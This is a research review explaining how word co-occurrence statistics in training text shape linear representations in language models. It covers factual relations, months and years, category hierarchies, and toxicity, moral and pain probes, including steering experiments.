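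A fixed count loosely fits the theory of static embeddings, in which the training time required to learn an eigenmode is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue λ. If λ is roughly proportional to how often a pair appears per unit of training, then every eigenmode is learned after about the same number of appearances. This assumption is generous, because the eigenvalues depend on co-occurrence relative to chance, while Merullo and colleagues used raw counts.

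The thresholds also have exceptions. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time, and causality was 44%. The stars' names may explain this. The dataset includes stars such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for Cancer, so a model can often work out the constellation without having seen the two together.

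Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression that uses measurements of linearity to estimate how often a term appeared in a model's training text. It worked on GPT-J without further training. This could help researchers study models whose developers keep the training text secret, though the workshop paper describes the estimates as noisy and the signal as weak but significant.

This evidence is all correlational. Models also answer questions about frequent facts more accurately, and accuracy was highly correlated with linearity, so the counts may predict how well a model knows a relation more than how it stores it. A causal test would have to change the counts. *Rewriting History* (2025) does this by editing training batches of OLMo 2, but it tests whether the model learns the fact and doesn't measure linearity.

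### Other explanations for the correlation

Rohweder and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on OLMo-3-7B with 28 relations and found a weaker link. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with object frequency and 0.14 with subject frequency. They measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted two names as co-occurring if both appeared anywhere in a document, so the weaker link isn't clear evidence against the earlier finding. With so few relations, one mistake can also change a correlation substantially. Two relations about US presidents and years at first got perfect faithfulness because the model and the formula both predicted a blank space before the number, which would have lowered the paper's main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

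A relation's linearity correlates mainly with a score that uses no information about the relation. For France, the researchers compute the derivatives for the neutral prompt "France is known for" and check how high the correct answer, "Paris", ranks in the resulting output. Relations whose answers rank high also tend to be linear, with a correlation of 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. So a relation seems to be linear when its answer is prominent in the subject's hidden state. When the model wrote freely about a subject, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time but a person's father only 11% of the time.

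Prominence may still come from the training text. If most documents about a city mention its country, the country should become prominent. This can be measured as the share of documents about the subject that also mention the object. Pooled over all the pairs in a relation, that share had a correlation of 0.55 with faithfulness, somewhat better than the raw count. Differences between countries also suggest that the training text matters. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. The formula found 7 of 9 capitals for countries from the original dataset, but only 5 of 13 for the added countries, which are rarer in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, it produced "Paris".

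The same experiment shows that little of the map is specific to the relation. When the researchers kept the constant *b* for capitals but took *W* from the relation for largest cities, the formula still produced 12 capitals, as many as before. The constant alone produced none. The subject's hidden state apparently contains several answers, and the constant helps select the right kind.

If so, an ordinary probe on the subject should also find the answers. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that such probes work in five language models, and work much better on middle and late layers than on the input vectors. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained probes for 70 relations in 11 models, for example to read "Europe" from the hidden state at "Paris". They then taught each model a disguised version of the relation,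 in which every European place had a crab as its emblem and every Asian place had a zebra, and tested the model on held-out places.

The better the probe had worked before this training, the more often the model gave the right animal, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. How well the model could state the original fact was less predictive (0.63 to 0.74). Controlling for how often the subjects appear in a public training corpus barely changed the main result (0.85 to 0.91), so linearity doesn't just reflect knowledge or the subject's frequency. Mehri and Schütze didn't count how often subjects and objects appear together, so co-occurrence could still account for part of the correlation.

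No single count fully explains how linearly a model represents factual relations. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, found that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation, but the number of times "France" and "Paris" occur together is the same for every wording. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* proposes that linearity also depends on how useful a combination of features is for predicting the next word, which co-occurrence does not measure. When a model has few dimensions, training favours combinations that are both useful in this way and common in the text. In the simplest case, usefulness and frequency multiply.

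### Months on a circle

Karkada and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together in Wikipedia, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. For example, January and February are about as strongly associated as November and December. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked this on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. They found that the average association for each interval explained 87% of the variation between pairs of months.

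This regularity is enough to derive the geometry. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let *C*(*d*) be the entry of the table *M*\* for two months that are *d* months apart. Every row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table circulant. The eigenmodes of such a table are waves. To see this, give month *j* the value cos(2π*kj*/12), a wave that repeats *k* times a year, and multiply by the table. The result for month *i* is

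Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*k*(*i* − *d*)/12) = cos(2π*ki*/12) × Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12).

Expanding the cosine also produces a sine term, but it cancels because *C*(*d*) = *C*(−*d*). Multiplication therefore returns the same wave, scaled by the eigenvalue

λₖ = Σ_d *C*(*d*) cos(2π*kd*/12).

The sine wave with the same *k* has the same eigenvalue, so the two come as a pair. Putting them into the earlier formula for word vectors gives month *i* the coordinates

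√(λₖ/6) × ( cos(2π*ki*/12), sin(2π*ki*/12) )

for each *k* from 1 to 5. With *k* = 1, the months lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart. With *k* = 2, they go round a second circle twice, in steps of 60 degrees.

The size of each circle depends on how quickly the association fades with distance between months. If *C*(*d*) is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every month of distance, the eigenvalues for *k* = 1, 2 and 3 are 1.98, 0.98 and 0.61. The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so a plot of the two leading directions shows a simple circle, and the faster waves bend it in further dimensions. Storan and colleagues measured median steps of 31 and 66 degrees on the first two circles, close to the predicted 30 and 60. Each month's vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with its predicted position, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the labels.

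Karkada and colleagues found the same circle in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The exception was "May", which is also an ordinary verb. Its static vector lies off the circle, which is consistent with the formula for words with several senses. Its hidden state in Gemma also stayed off the circle when the prompt was the word alone, but moved toward its expected place on the circle from layer to layer when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

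A probe with a single direction can accurately separate winter from summer, but it gives spring and autumn the same score and so captures only half of the structure.

Storan and colleagues extend the argument to other symmetries. Moving a piece into another key leaves the relations between its chords unchanged, and so does a mirror operation that exchanges major and minor chords. In Bach's chorales, these two symmetries explained 82% of the variation in how often chords occur together, and the theory's predicted positions for the chord vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the real ones.

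### Reading a year off a curve

Unlike months, years don't wrap around. If the association between two years fades exponentially with the time between them, the eigenmodes are still waves, but they no longer fit into the period a whole number of times. The years therefore form an open, bent curve with ripples instead of a closed circle. A wave with frequency *k* has a squared amplitude proportional to 1/(1 + σ²*k*²), where σ sets how slowly the association fades, so slow waves again dominate. In Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia embedding, the curve for the years from 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they break the regular pattern.

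Linear probes can still recover the year from this curve, because adding up waves can approximate a straight line. If we rescale the period to run from −1 to 1, the position *x* is

*x* = (2/π) × [ sin(π*x*) − sin(2π*x*)/2 + sin(3π*x*)/3 − … ].

The first wave accounts for 61% of the variance of *x*, and the first five for 89%. The first *n* waves leave roughly 6/(π²*n*) of the variance unexplained. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for evenly spaced words on a cycle, and their results for the years 1900 to 2020 improved at about the predicted rate as the probes used more coordinates.

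Using more coordinates didn't always improve the probe's predictions on held-out years. With 60 training examples, the test error rose sharply when the probe used about 60 coordinates, enough to fit every example exactly. Penalizing large weights removed this peak. A successful linear probe is also weak evidence that a concept is a single straight direction, since here the years lie on a curve and the probe combines many directions to read them.

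### Deleting every pair of months

Removing the counts for pairs of months does not destroy the circle, even though the derivation starts from those counts. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance, which makes all 144 entries for those pairs zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (with "May" left out when choosing the directions), and the inner products between their vectors closely matched the original entries.

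The information comes from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable *t*, the time of year. Each seasonal word *i* has a favourite time *t*ᵢ, and its frequency varies around the year:

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) × [ 1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ) ],

where *g* is largest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. Averaging over *t*, as in the earlier calculation for a yes-or-no property, gives

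P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*) P(*j*) × [ 1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ) ],

where *K* depends only on the interval between the two favourite times. The rule for months therefore holds for all seasonal words. As with the deleted analogy pairs, the eigenvalues grow with the number of words involved, while zeroing 144 entries, none larger than 2 in size, can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24.

This result depends on compression. An idealised embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table also reproduces the zeros, and the circle disappears. With 1,000 dimensions, the embedding is limited to patterns that many words share, and these place the months correctly.

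To check the explanation, the researchers built a small table of counts for the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without any month pairs, and it was enough to recover the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. With *H* seasonal words, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*H*, as expected from averaging many noisy clues. These experiments changed tables of counts for static embeddings. Deleting the corresponding sentences from a language model's training text and retraining it would be a stronger test.

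### Broad categories before narrow ones

The same approach explains hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, measured the distance between words in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns from general to specific. "Bird" is one step from "animal" and two from "fish". On average, the association between two words fell exponentially with distance. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the kernel 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance), so each additional step reduces the association to about 29% of its previous value.

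Suppose a tree has two branches, plants and animals, that divide in the same way. Swapping the branches leaves all distances, and therefore the table, unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each eigenmode contrasts the two sides of some split, except for those that depend only on a word's level in the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that the strongest contrast for a broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as the strongest contrast for a narrower one. For a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, their kernel gives an eigenvalue of about 2.7 for plants against animals and 1.8 for birds against fish.

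They compared these predictions with word2vec-style vectors and with the output vectors of Gemma 2B, sampling up to 5,000 trees for each top-level word. In both, the leading directions matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling the words. Vectors computed from the fitted kernel also have almost the same property that earlier work found in language models, where the difference between the vectors for a category and its parent category is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. That finding had seemed to need a special mechanism for hierarchies. The tests leave out ambiguous words and don't cover the hidden states that probes read.

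### Pairings and attributes

Counts of particular pairs appear to matter for facts but not for months, and the difference may be how many words share the information. A person's mother is the answer for only one or a few people, so hardly any other text can help the model connect the two names. The time of year affects thousands of words, so no one pair is essential. Rohweder and colleagues' relations range between these extremes. Landmarks share a handful of continents, with about 189 landmarks to each, and faithfulness was 92%. For people and their mothers, where nearly every answer is different, it was 7%. Capitals are also unique to their countries but reached 88%, so a relation can be linear even when every answer is different, perhaps because countries and capitals so often appear together.

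The evidence for direct counts is still weaker than the evidence for shared effects, because nobody has deleted the pairs in a relation and then measured causality. Some of the 0.82 correlation could come from neighbours that frequent pairs have in common, as with the analogies that survived deletion.

Most safety concepts are more like the time of year than a capital city because they affect words across the vocabulary. How often the word "toxic" appears, for example, should matter little for decoding toxicity, and the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,400 co-occurrences don't apply. If harmful requests form a hierarchy like that of organisms, a probe should separate harmful from harmless requests more easily than fraud from theft.

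Truth is a mixed case because "true" is an attribute that many statements share, but whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on the pairing of Paris with France. A truth probe should therefore do better on statements whose subject and object often occur together in the corpus. Researchers could test this in OLMo by sorting the statements in a truth dataset by subject-object co-occurrence count before training the probe.

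## Toxicity

The evidence on factual relations is correlational, but the evidence on toxicity includes an experiment. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained the same model several times with different amounts of abusive forum posts, then compared how well linear probes detected toxicity. They expected a concept rare in the training text to share its direction with other concepts, and first looked for this in a toy model.

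### Twelve features in four dimensions

To measure how much features overlap in superposition, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of | *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ |,

where every direction *v* has length one. A feature perpendicular to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and a feature that lies on the same line as another has an entanglement of 1. The definition uses the absolute value because moving along a direction also changes any feature that points the opposite way.

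There is a limit to how small the overlaps can be. For *N* directions in *M* dimensions, the squares of all *N*² inner products add up to at least *N*²/*M*. Of these, *N* are the product of a direction with itself and equal 1. The average square of the other *N*(*N* − 1) is therefore at least

( *N*²/*M* − *N* ) / ( *N*(*N* − 1) ) = (*N* − *M*) / ( (*N* − 1) *M* ).

With 12 features in 4 dimensions this is 8/44, and its square root is 0.43. That is the minimum for the largest entanglement and for the quadratic mean, although Li and colleagues treat it as the minimum for the average. A single feature can have much less entanglement if the others overlap more with each other, so a common feature could in principle get a direction almost to itself while rare features become more entangled.

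The toy training data came from three repeating patterns over the same four symbols. Each pattern produces four different sequences, for a total of 12 features, but the transformer's hidden states had only four dimensions. Li and colleagues reduced the amount of data from one pattern and trained ten models on each mixture. The well-represented features had an average entanglement of about 0.8, nearly twice the theoretical minimum. The rare features were more entangled, but they approached that average as their share of the data grew.

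This agrees with the theory of static embeddings, in which a rare property has a small eigenvalue. But the toy features are unrelated sequences, while toxicity is correlated with anger, politics and insults. In the autoencoder trained on Wikipedia passages, overlap between correlated features could be useful.

### Adding 4chan to the training text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B models on C4, a collection of web pages filtered to remove toxic and low-quality text, mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They increased the 4chan data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds at each step. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

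The probing texts come from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built to make toxicity hard to detect from obvious words. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, generated its 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups from prompts containing examples in the desired tone. About 98% contain no slurs or swear words. Each group has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, so the group's name doesn't predict the label. In an earlier dataset of social media posts, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were in toxic posts, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for the word "Jewish".

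Some lexical cues probably remain. The toxic examples shown to GPT-3 came from hate forums and Reddit, and the harmless ones came from blogs and news articles, so GPT-3 may have copied each source's style as well as its attitude. Li and colleagues report no word-count score for these texts.

They used 8,960 human-labelled statements, four fifths of them for training. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The average probe was more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean model (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18. The paper gives no unit, but these must be percentage points, because a difference between two accuracies written as fractions can't exceed 1.

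The gain of about 0.9 points is small. The p-value seems to treat the heads as independent observations, although all the heads in a model come from the same training run and process the same statements. With about 1,800 validation statements, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about one point, and averaging over heads removes only part of that error.

Some heads may have improved by more than the average. The model trained with 4chan data had more heads with high accuracy, which Li and colleagues consider more important than the average because steering changes only the most accurate heads. If 30 heads accounted for the whole average gain, each would have improved by about 12 points. The paper's maps of all the heads also show a slight general increase, so the gain was probably less concentrated than that.

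Li and colleagues trained probes on another dataset of toxic comments and found the 50 tokens whose output vectors were closest to the probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the model trained with 4chan data, a difference that could easily be chance. The first list includes "fool" and "hate" but also "lava" and "WorldCat", and the second includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "helm" and "nearby". Both lists also contain names for minority groups, which suggests that the direction partly tracks whom a comment is about.

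### Steering toxicity away

Li and colleagues steered a model by shifting the outputs of its 30 most accurate heads along the toxicity direction as it generated text. They used prompts from ToxiGen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to provoke toxic completions. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the generated text from 0 to 100. Loss on ordinary web text measures damage to the model's general ability, so lower is better.

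| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

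Without steering, toxicity rose as the share of 4chan increased to 20%. With steering, at all three strengths, toxicity fell as the share increased to 10%, then rose again but stayed below the clean model's level.

If the extra data had made the direction less entangled, steering should do less damage for the same reduction in toxicity. Rows with similar losses are a better test of this than rows with the same steering strength, because strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with 4chan data and only 0.28 in the clean one. On ToxiGen, medium steering of the model with 4chan data gives a toxicity of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, compared with the clean model's 19.8 at 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicities for the same two rows are 14.3 and 13.3, so the advantage disappears, although the model with 4chan data keeps a small advantage under weak steering. The evidence for a less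 entangled direction therefore comes mostly from ToxiGen, the dataset on which Li and colleagues also trained their probes.

The best share of 10% has a possible explanation in the corpus theories, although Li and colleagues don't propose it. The earlier formula for the eigenvalue of a rare concept, *p*(1 − *p*) Σ *t*ᵢ², ignores the fact that toxic text also raises the overall frequency of its marker words. With that correction, a word that is 1 + *t* times as common in toxic text contributes

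*p*(1 − *p*) *t*² / (1 + *pt*)²,

which is largest when *p* = 1/(*t* + 2). A word nine times as common in toxic text therefore contributes most when 10% of the text is toxic, and a word three times as common contributes most at 25%. Beyond that point, toxic text raises the number of co-occurrences we would expect by chance faster than it raises the association. The match with 10% may be a coincidence, since the formula describes static embeddings and steering is not the same as decoding. Training probes on the models at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which already exist, would show whether decodability peaks in the same place.

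### Better linearity or better knowledge

Toxicity must already have been decodable in the clean model, because the average gain was so small. This is unsurprising, because filters for web text mostly remove explicit profanity and blocked sites, and would let through the politely worded prejudice in ToxiGen. The experiment therefore compares models trained on a little toxic text with models trained on a lot of it, and can't show what happens when a model has never encountered the concept.

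The models trained with 4chan data also saw up to 28% more text. Li and colleagues kept the clean text constant so that a shortage of it could not explain any harm, but the probes may have improved because of the extra training rather than the toxicity. They compared checkpoints trained on equal numbers of tokens on a general knowledge test and could have done the same for the probes. Even with equal totals, 4chan differs from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity, so another group of models should get the same amount of harmless forum text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a control of this kind when removing the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic from a small training corpus. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance equally but did not reduce the model's social bias as much. The study did not train probes for toxicity.

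A more basic problem is that Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy in OLMo can rise because the model represents toxicity more linearly or because it recognises toxicity better in general. The second explanation has independent support, because the models also got better at judging whether a statement was toxic from a four-example prompt as the share of 4chan data rose.

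Adding 4chan data also helped with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers and uses no linear direction. After this training, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3 for the models with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% 4chan data. A model that has learned more about toxicity could be easier to correct by any method.

The results therefore give clearer evidence of better knowledge of toxic language than of a more linear representation. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a non-linear probe on the same activations. If both probes improved equally, the model would have more information about toxicity, but if the linear probe caught up with the non-linear one, the representation would have become more linear.

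### A tag that marks harmful text

A second experiment, reported in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), kept the amount of training text constant at 600 billion tokens for each 1.7-billion-parameter model. The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger and turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals. In one version they also inserted a special tag into harmful text, with a 5% chance at every token. Different models saw this material from the start of training, only after 20% or 60% of training, or not at all.

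The earlier safety data was introduced in training, the better a linear probe on the last layer separated safe from unsafe web text. The improvement was slight without the tag and much clearer with it. "Unsafe" here includes dangerous instructions as well as toxic language. Starting earlier also meant using more safety data, so the result mixes the effects of timing and quantity.

The output formula predicts the tag's effect. Suppose a model gives the tag a probability of 5% after harmful text and 0.01% after safe text. Whatever the text is about, the tag's log-odds against a word whose probability doesn't change must be higher after harmful text by log 500, or 6.2, so the last hidden state shifts by the same amount along one direction. Sam and colleagues found similar trends in the first and middle layers, where the formula doesn't apply, although the probes separated the texts best in the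 last layer. The tag experiment is better evidence than the 4chan experiment that text statistics can create linear structure, but its statistic is artificial, because ordinary text has no single word that appears only after harmful text.

### What word counts already detect

The corpus theories predict that word counts alone can also detect toxicity. In Lee and Kondor's tests, TF-IDF reached an AUC of 0.90, between its scores for film-review sentiment (0.83) and jailbreaks (0.98). Most of the probes they compared with TF-IDF came from another model, which put the probes at a disadvantage. Probes trained and tested in the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three concepts.

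Ranking by word counts puts about 10% of toxic-harmless pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.4% for the probe. For sentiment the figures are 17% and 2.5%, and for jailbreaks the two methods have about the same error rate. So vocabulary is enough for jailbreaks in this dataset and for much of toxicity, while sentiment depends more on how words combine.

Lee and Kondor's harder tests show how much the toxicity probe transferred to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B depends on particular words.

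| Concept and classifier | Ordinary test | Without the 50 most predictive words | Similar vocabulary in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, word counts | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity, probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks, word counts | 0.98 | No positive examples left | 0.83 |
| Jailbreaks, probe | 0.93 | No positive examples left | 0.78 |
| Sentiment, word counts | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
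| Sentiment, probe | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Removing every text with one of the 50 most predictive words did not hurt the toxicity probe, so it detects more than well-known insults. But it may still rely only on vocabulary. The word counter had only about 380 toxic training examples to learn from, and it can't use a word that never appeared in them. A language model has already learned from billions of words that a rare insult appears in similar contexts to common ones. If the hidden states for rare and common insults share a direction, a probe trained on the common ones will also respond to the rare ones. Co-occurrence theories predict this kind of generalisation.

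This explanation fits the test with similar vocabulary less well. The probe's score fell by 0.10 there but was still 0.15 above the word counter's, which suggests that the probe also uses some information about how the words combine. Even so, matching the vocabulary doesn't remove every lexical cue. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which covers risky text more broadly, classifiers based on word and character counts and trained on ordinary data scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar data but only 0.54 to 0.57 on closely matched pairs. When the training data included matched pairs, simple text classifiers recovered to between 0.87 and 0.96. On one set of pairs, probes on the activations of three models did no better than these classifiers.

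Lee and Kondor's word counter might recover in the same way if they trained it on matched texts. A second useful baseline would average static embeddings learned from a large corpus, because these would carry the same kind of knowledge about rare insults that the probe gets from pretraining. If this baseline matched the probe on ordinary comments but did worse on ToxiGen, co-occurrence would explain how the probe detects hostile vocabulary, and the transformer's later processing would have to explain how the probe detects politely worded prejudice.

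## Moral wrongness, emotion and pain

Moral judgement, emotion and pain all have large vocabularies, so probes should detect them early in a model's training, and much of the probes' accuracy should come from words alone. One kind of experiment tests the timing by following probes through the training of a single model. Another tests the contribution of words by replacing the model's activations with averaged static embeddings, a baseline still missing for toxicity.

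### Loaded words first, combinations later

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used 37 public checkpoints to follow OLMo-2 1B through its first 36,000 training steps, or about 76 billion tokens. The study tested at each checkpoint whether linear probes could distinguish the two sentences in matched pairs from four datasets.

The ordinary moral pairs differ in one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The sentiment pairs also differ in one word, such as "excellent" or "terrible". A third dataset keeps the action the same and changes a milder word that makes the action right or wrong in context. For example, someone lies to their parents to protect or humiliate a younger brother, or a judge frees an innocent or guilty prisoner. The fourth dataset pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The table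 gives the accuracy of a TF-IDF classifier on each dataset and the average accuracy of the probes over all 16 layers.

| What differs within a pair | Word counts | Step at which probes reach 0.70 | Probes at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| A mild word that changes the moral meaning | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
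| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

Probes could detect morally loaded words after about 2 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the model's full training. The probes succeeded sooner on datasets where word counts did better. This held across all four datasets, but four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random order would match exactly 1 time in 24. The order of the last two is also uncertain, because probes succeeded on the mild words at step 4,000 for two random splits of the data and at step 7,000 for the other two.

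The averaging account of sentence vectors explains this order well. The probes read the average of a sentence's hidden states. If those were only word vectors, replacing word *a* with word *b* in a sentence of *n* words would change the probe's score by

*w* · ( *v*(*b*) − *v*(*a*) ) / *n*,

whatever the other words were. That is enough for the loaded pairs, since "betrayed" and "cheated" are bad in almost any sentence. It isn't enough for the mild ones. "Guilty" makes it wrong to free a prisoner and right to jail one, but the formula gives the word the same effect in both cases. The model has to combine the words before an average can show the difference.

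The loaded and mild pairs differ in a similar way across layers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed moral foundations with the same loaded pairs and found that they were already decodable in the first layer of the finished model. Probes for the mild pairs worked best in layers 8 to 10.

To check whether the model combines words, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three of the four sentence patterns in the mild dataset and tested them on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words. In the fully trained model, the probes scored 0.85 and word counts scored 0.60. But word counts give no information about words absent from the training patterns, while averaged static embeddings do. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all unpleasant, so a probe for unpleasantness would transfer between many of the patterns without combining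 words. Transfer first beat word counts at step 2,000, just when sentiment became decodable, which is consistent with the probes detecting unpleasantness.

Some of the pairs are evidence against the explanation that the probes only track how pleasant individual words are. In one pair, someone gives the last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one, and the better act contains the less pleasant word, "hungry". The probes scored at least 0.80 on every held-out pattern, including the one with this pair. The model therefore probably combines words, but testing averaged static embeddings would show how much of the 0.85 score depends on combining them.

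Reblitz-Richardson also fine-tuned the model's step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin. The probes for loaded words ended at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.75, so moral content made no visible difference. But each run covered only about 2 million tokens, a thousandth of what the model had already been trained on, so only a large effect would have shown up. The repeated statements did make the probes more sensitive to noise added to the activations, but that difference was barely significant after correcting for the size of the activations.

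### Moral foundations in base models

In psychology, moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used short scenarios to find a direction for each foundation, then projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto these directions. They found some separation for all five foundations in all seven base models they tested, so pretraining alone was enough to produce these directions, as the corpus theories predict. Post-training strengthened some directions, such as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened others, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

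The separation was modest. Even at the best layer, the scores of posts with and without a given foundation differed by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to AUCs between about 0.55 and 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. The test was hard because Reddit posts look little like the tidy scenarios used to define the directions.

Probes for the foundations can look much better on a small test set. Reblitz-Richardson added liberty as a sixth foundation and got a peak accuracy of 100% for all six in OLMo-2 1B, but warns against reading this as a precise estimate. Each test set had 8 to 16 examples, and even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 0.79. Reporting the best of 16 layers also makes a perfect score more likely. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.9 gets all 16 examples right 19% of the time. If the layers were independent and each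 had such a probe, at least one probe would get a perfect score 96% of the time. Real layers are highly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but a perfect peak is still a poor measure of true accuracy.

The directions for the six foundations overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. Co-occurrence theories predict an overlap if texts about different moral concerns share much of their vocabulary. Care and sanctity were the most consistent pair. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to corpus statistics but did not count them. OLMo's training text is public, so someone could. The study did not include emotional but morally neutral sentences for comparison, so the shared component may be emotional instead of moral.

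### Places and dates from averaged word vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published probing analyses with the same linear decoders but replaced the language models' activations with static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText). Each name, sentence or story became the plain average of its word vectors, without the frequency weights that improve such averages. Barenholtz treats the results as a lower bound on what word associations can support.

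Two of the analyses concern places and historical figures, whose coordinates and dates Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had decoded from Llama-2. Averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.87 and 0.78. Much of the gap came from names that don't identify a particular place or person. Barenholtz also tried static vectors trained on Wikipedia, each of which represents a single place or person. On the items that have such a vector, these reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.90 and 0.82 for Llama-2-7B.

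Most of this accuracy comes from getting the country or century right. A predictor given only the country, which guesses the average position of its places, reaches 0.96 to 0.97. Word vectors contain some unexpected cues to the country. For example, the vectors of eastern place names lie closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors of western place names lie closer to those of American universities. Within a country, Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes had a correlation of 0.35 with the true ones, which is still poor but better than GloVe's 0.06.

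### Pain against fear, anger and numbness

The pain analysis uses sentences from *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). The paper's main dataset has 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral and cognitive pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Another 100 sentences serve as controls and describe fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The pain direction is the difference between the means of the two sets, with the directions along which the control sentences vary most removed.

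In 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, this direction separated held-out sentences with AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00. Base models did about as well as post-trained ones, and small models about as well as large ones. Barenholtz got 0.85 to 0.88 from averaged word vectors, using the same sentences and recipe. The best classifier based on surface features such as keywords had reached only 0.73. Keyword classifiers can't use words missing from their few training sentences, so the researchers who built this one were premature in concluding from its score that the separation was not lexical.

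The word vectors did worse on some of the other controls. They separated pain from intense positive experiences with AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models separated the two. Both methods scored sentences about painless injuries well below painful ones.

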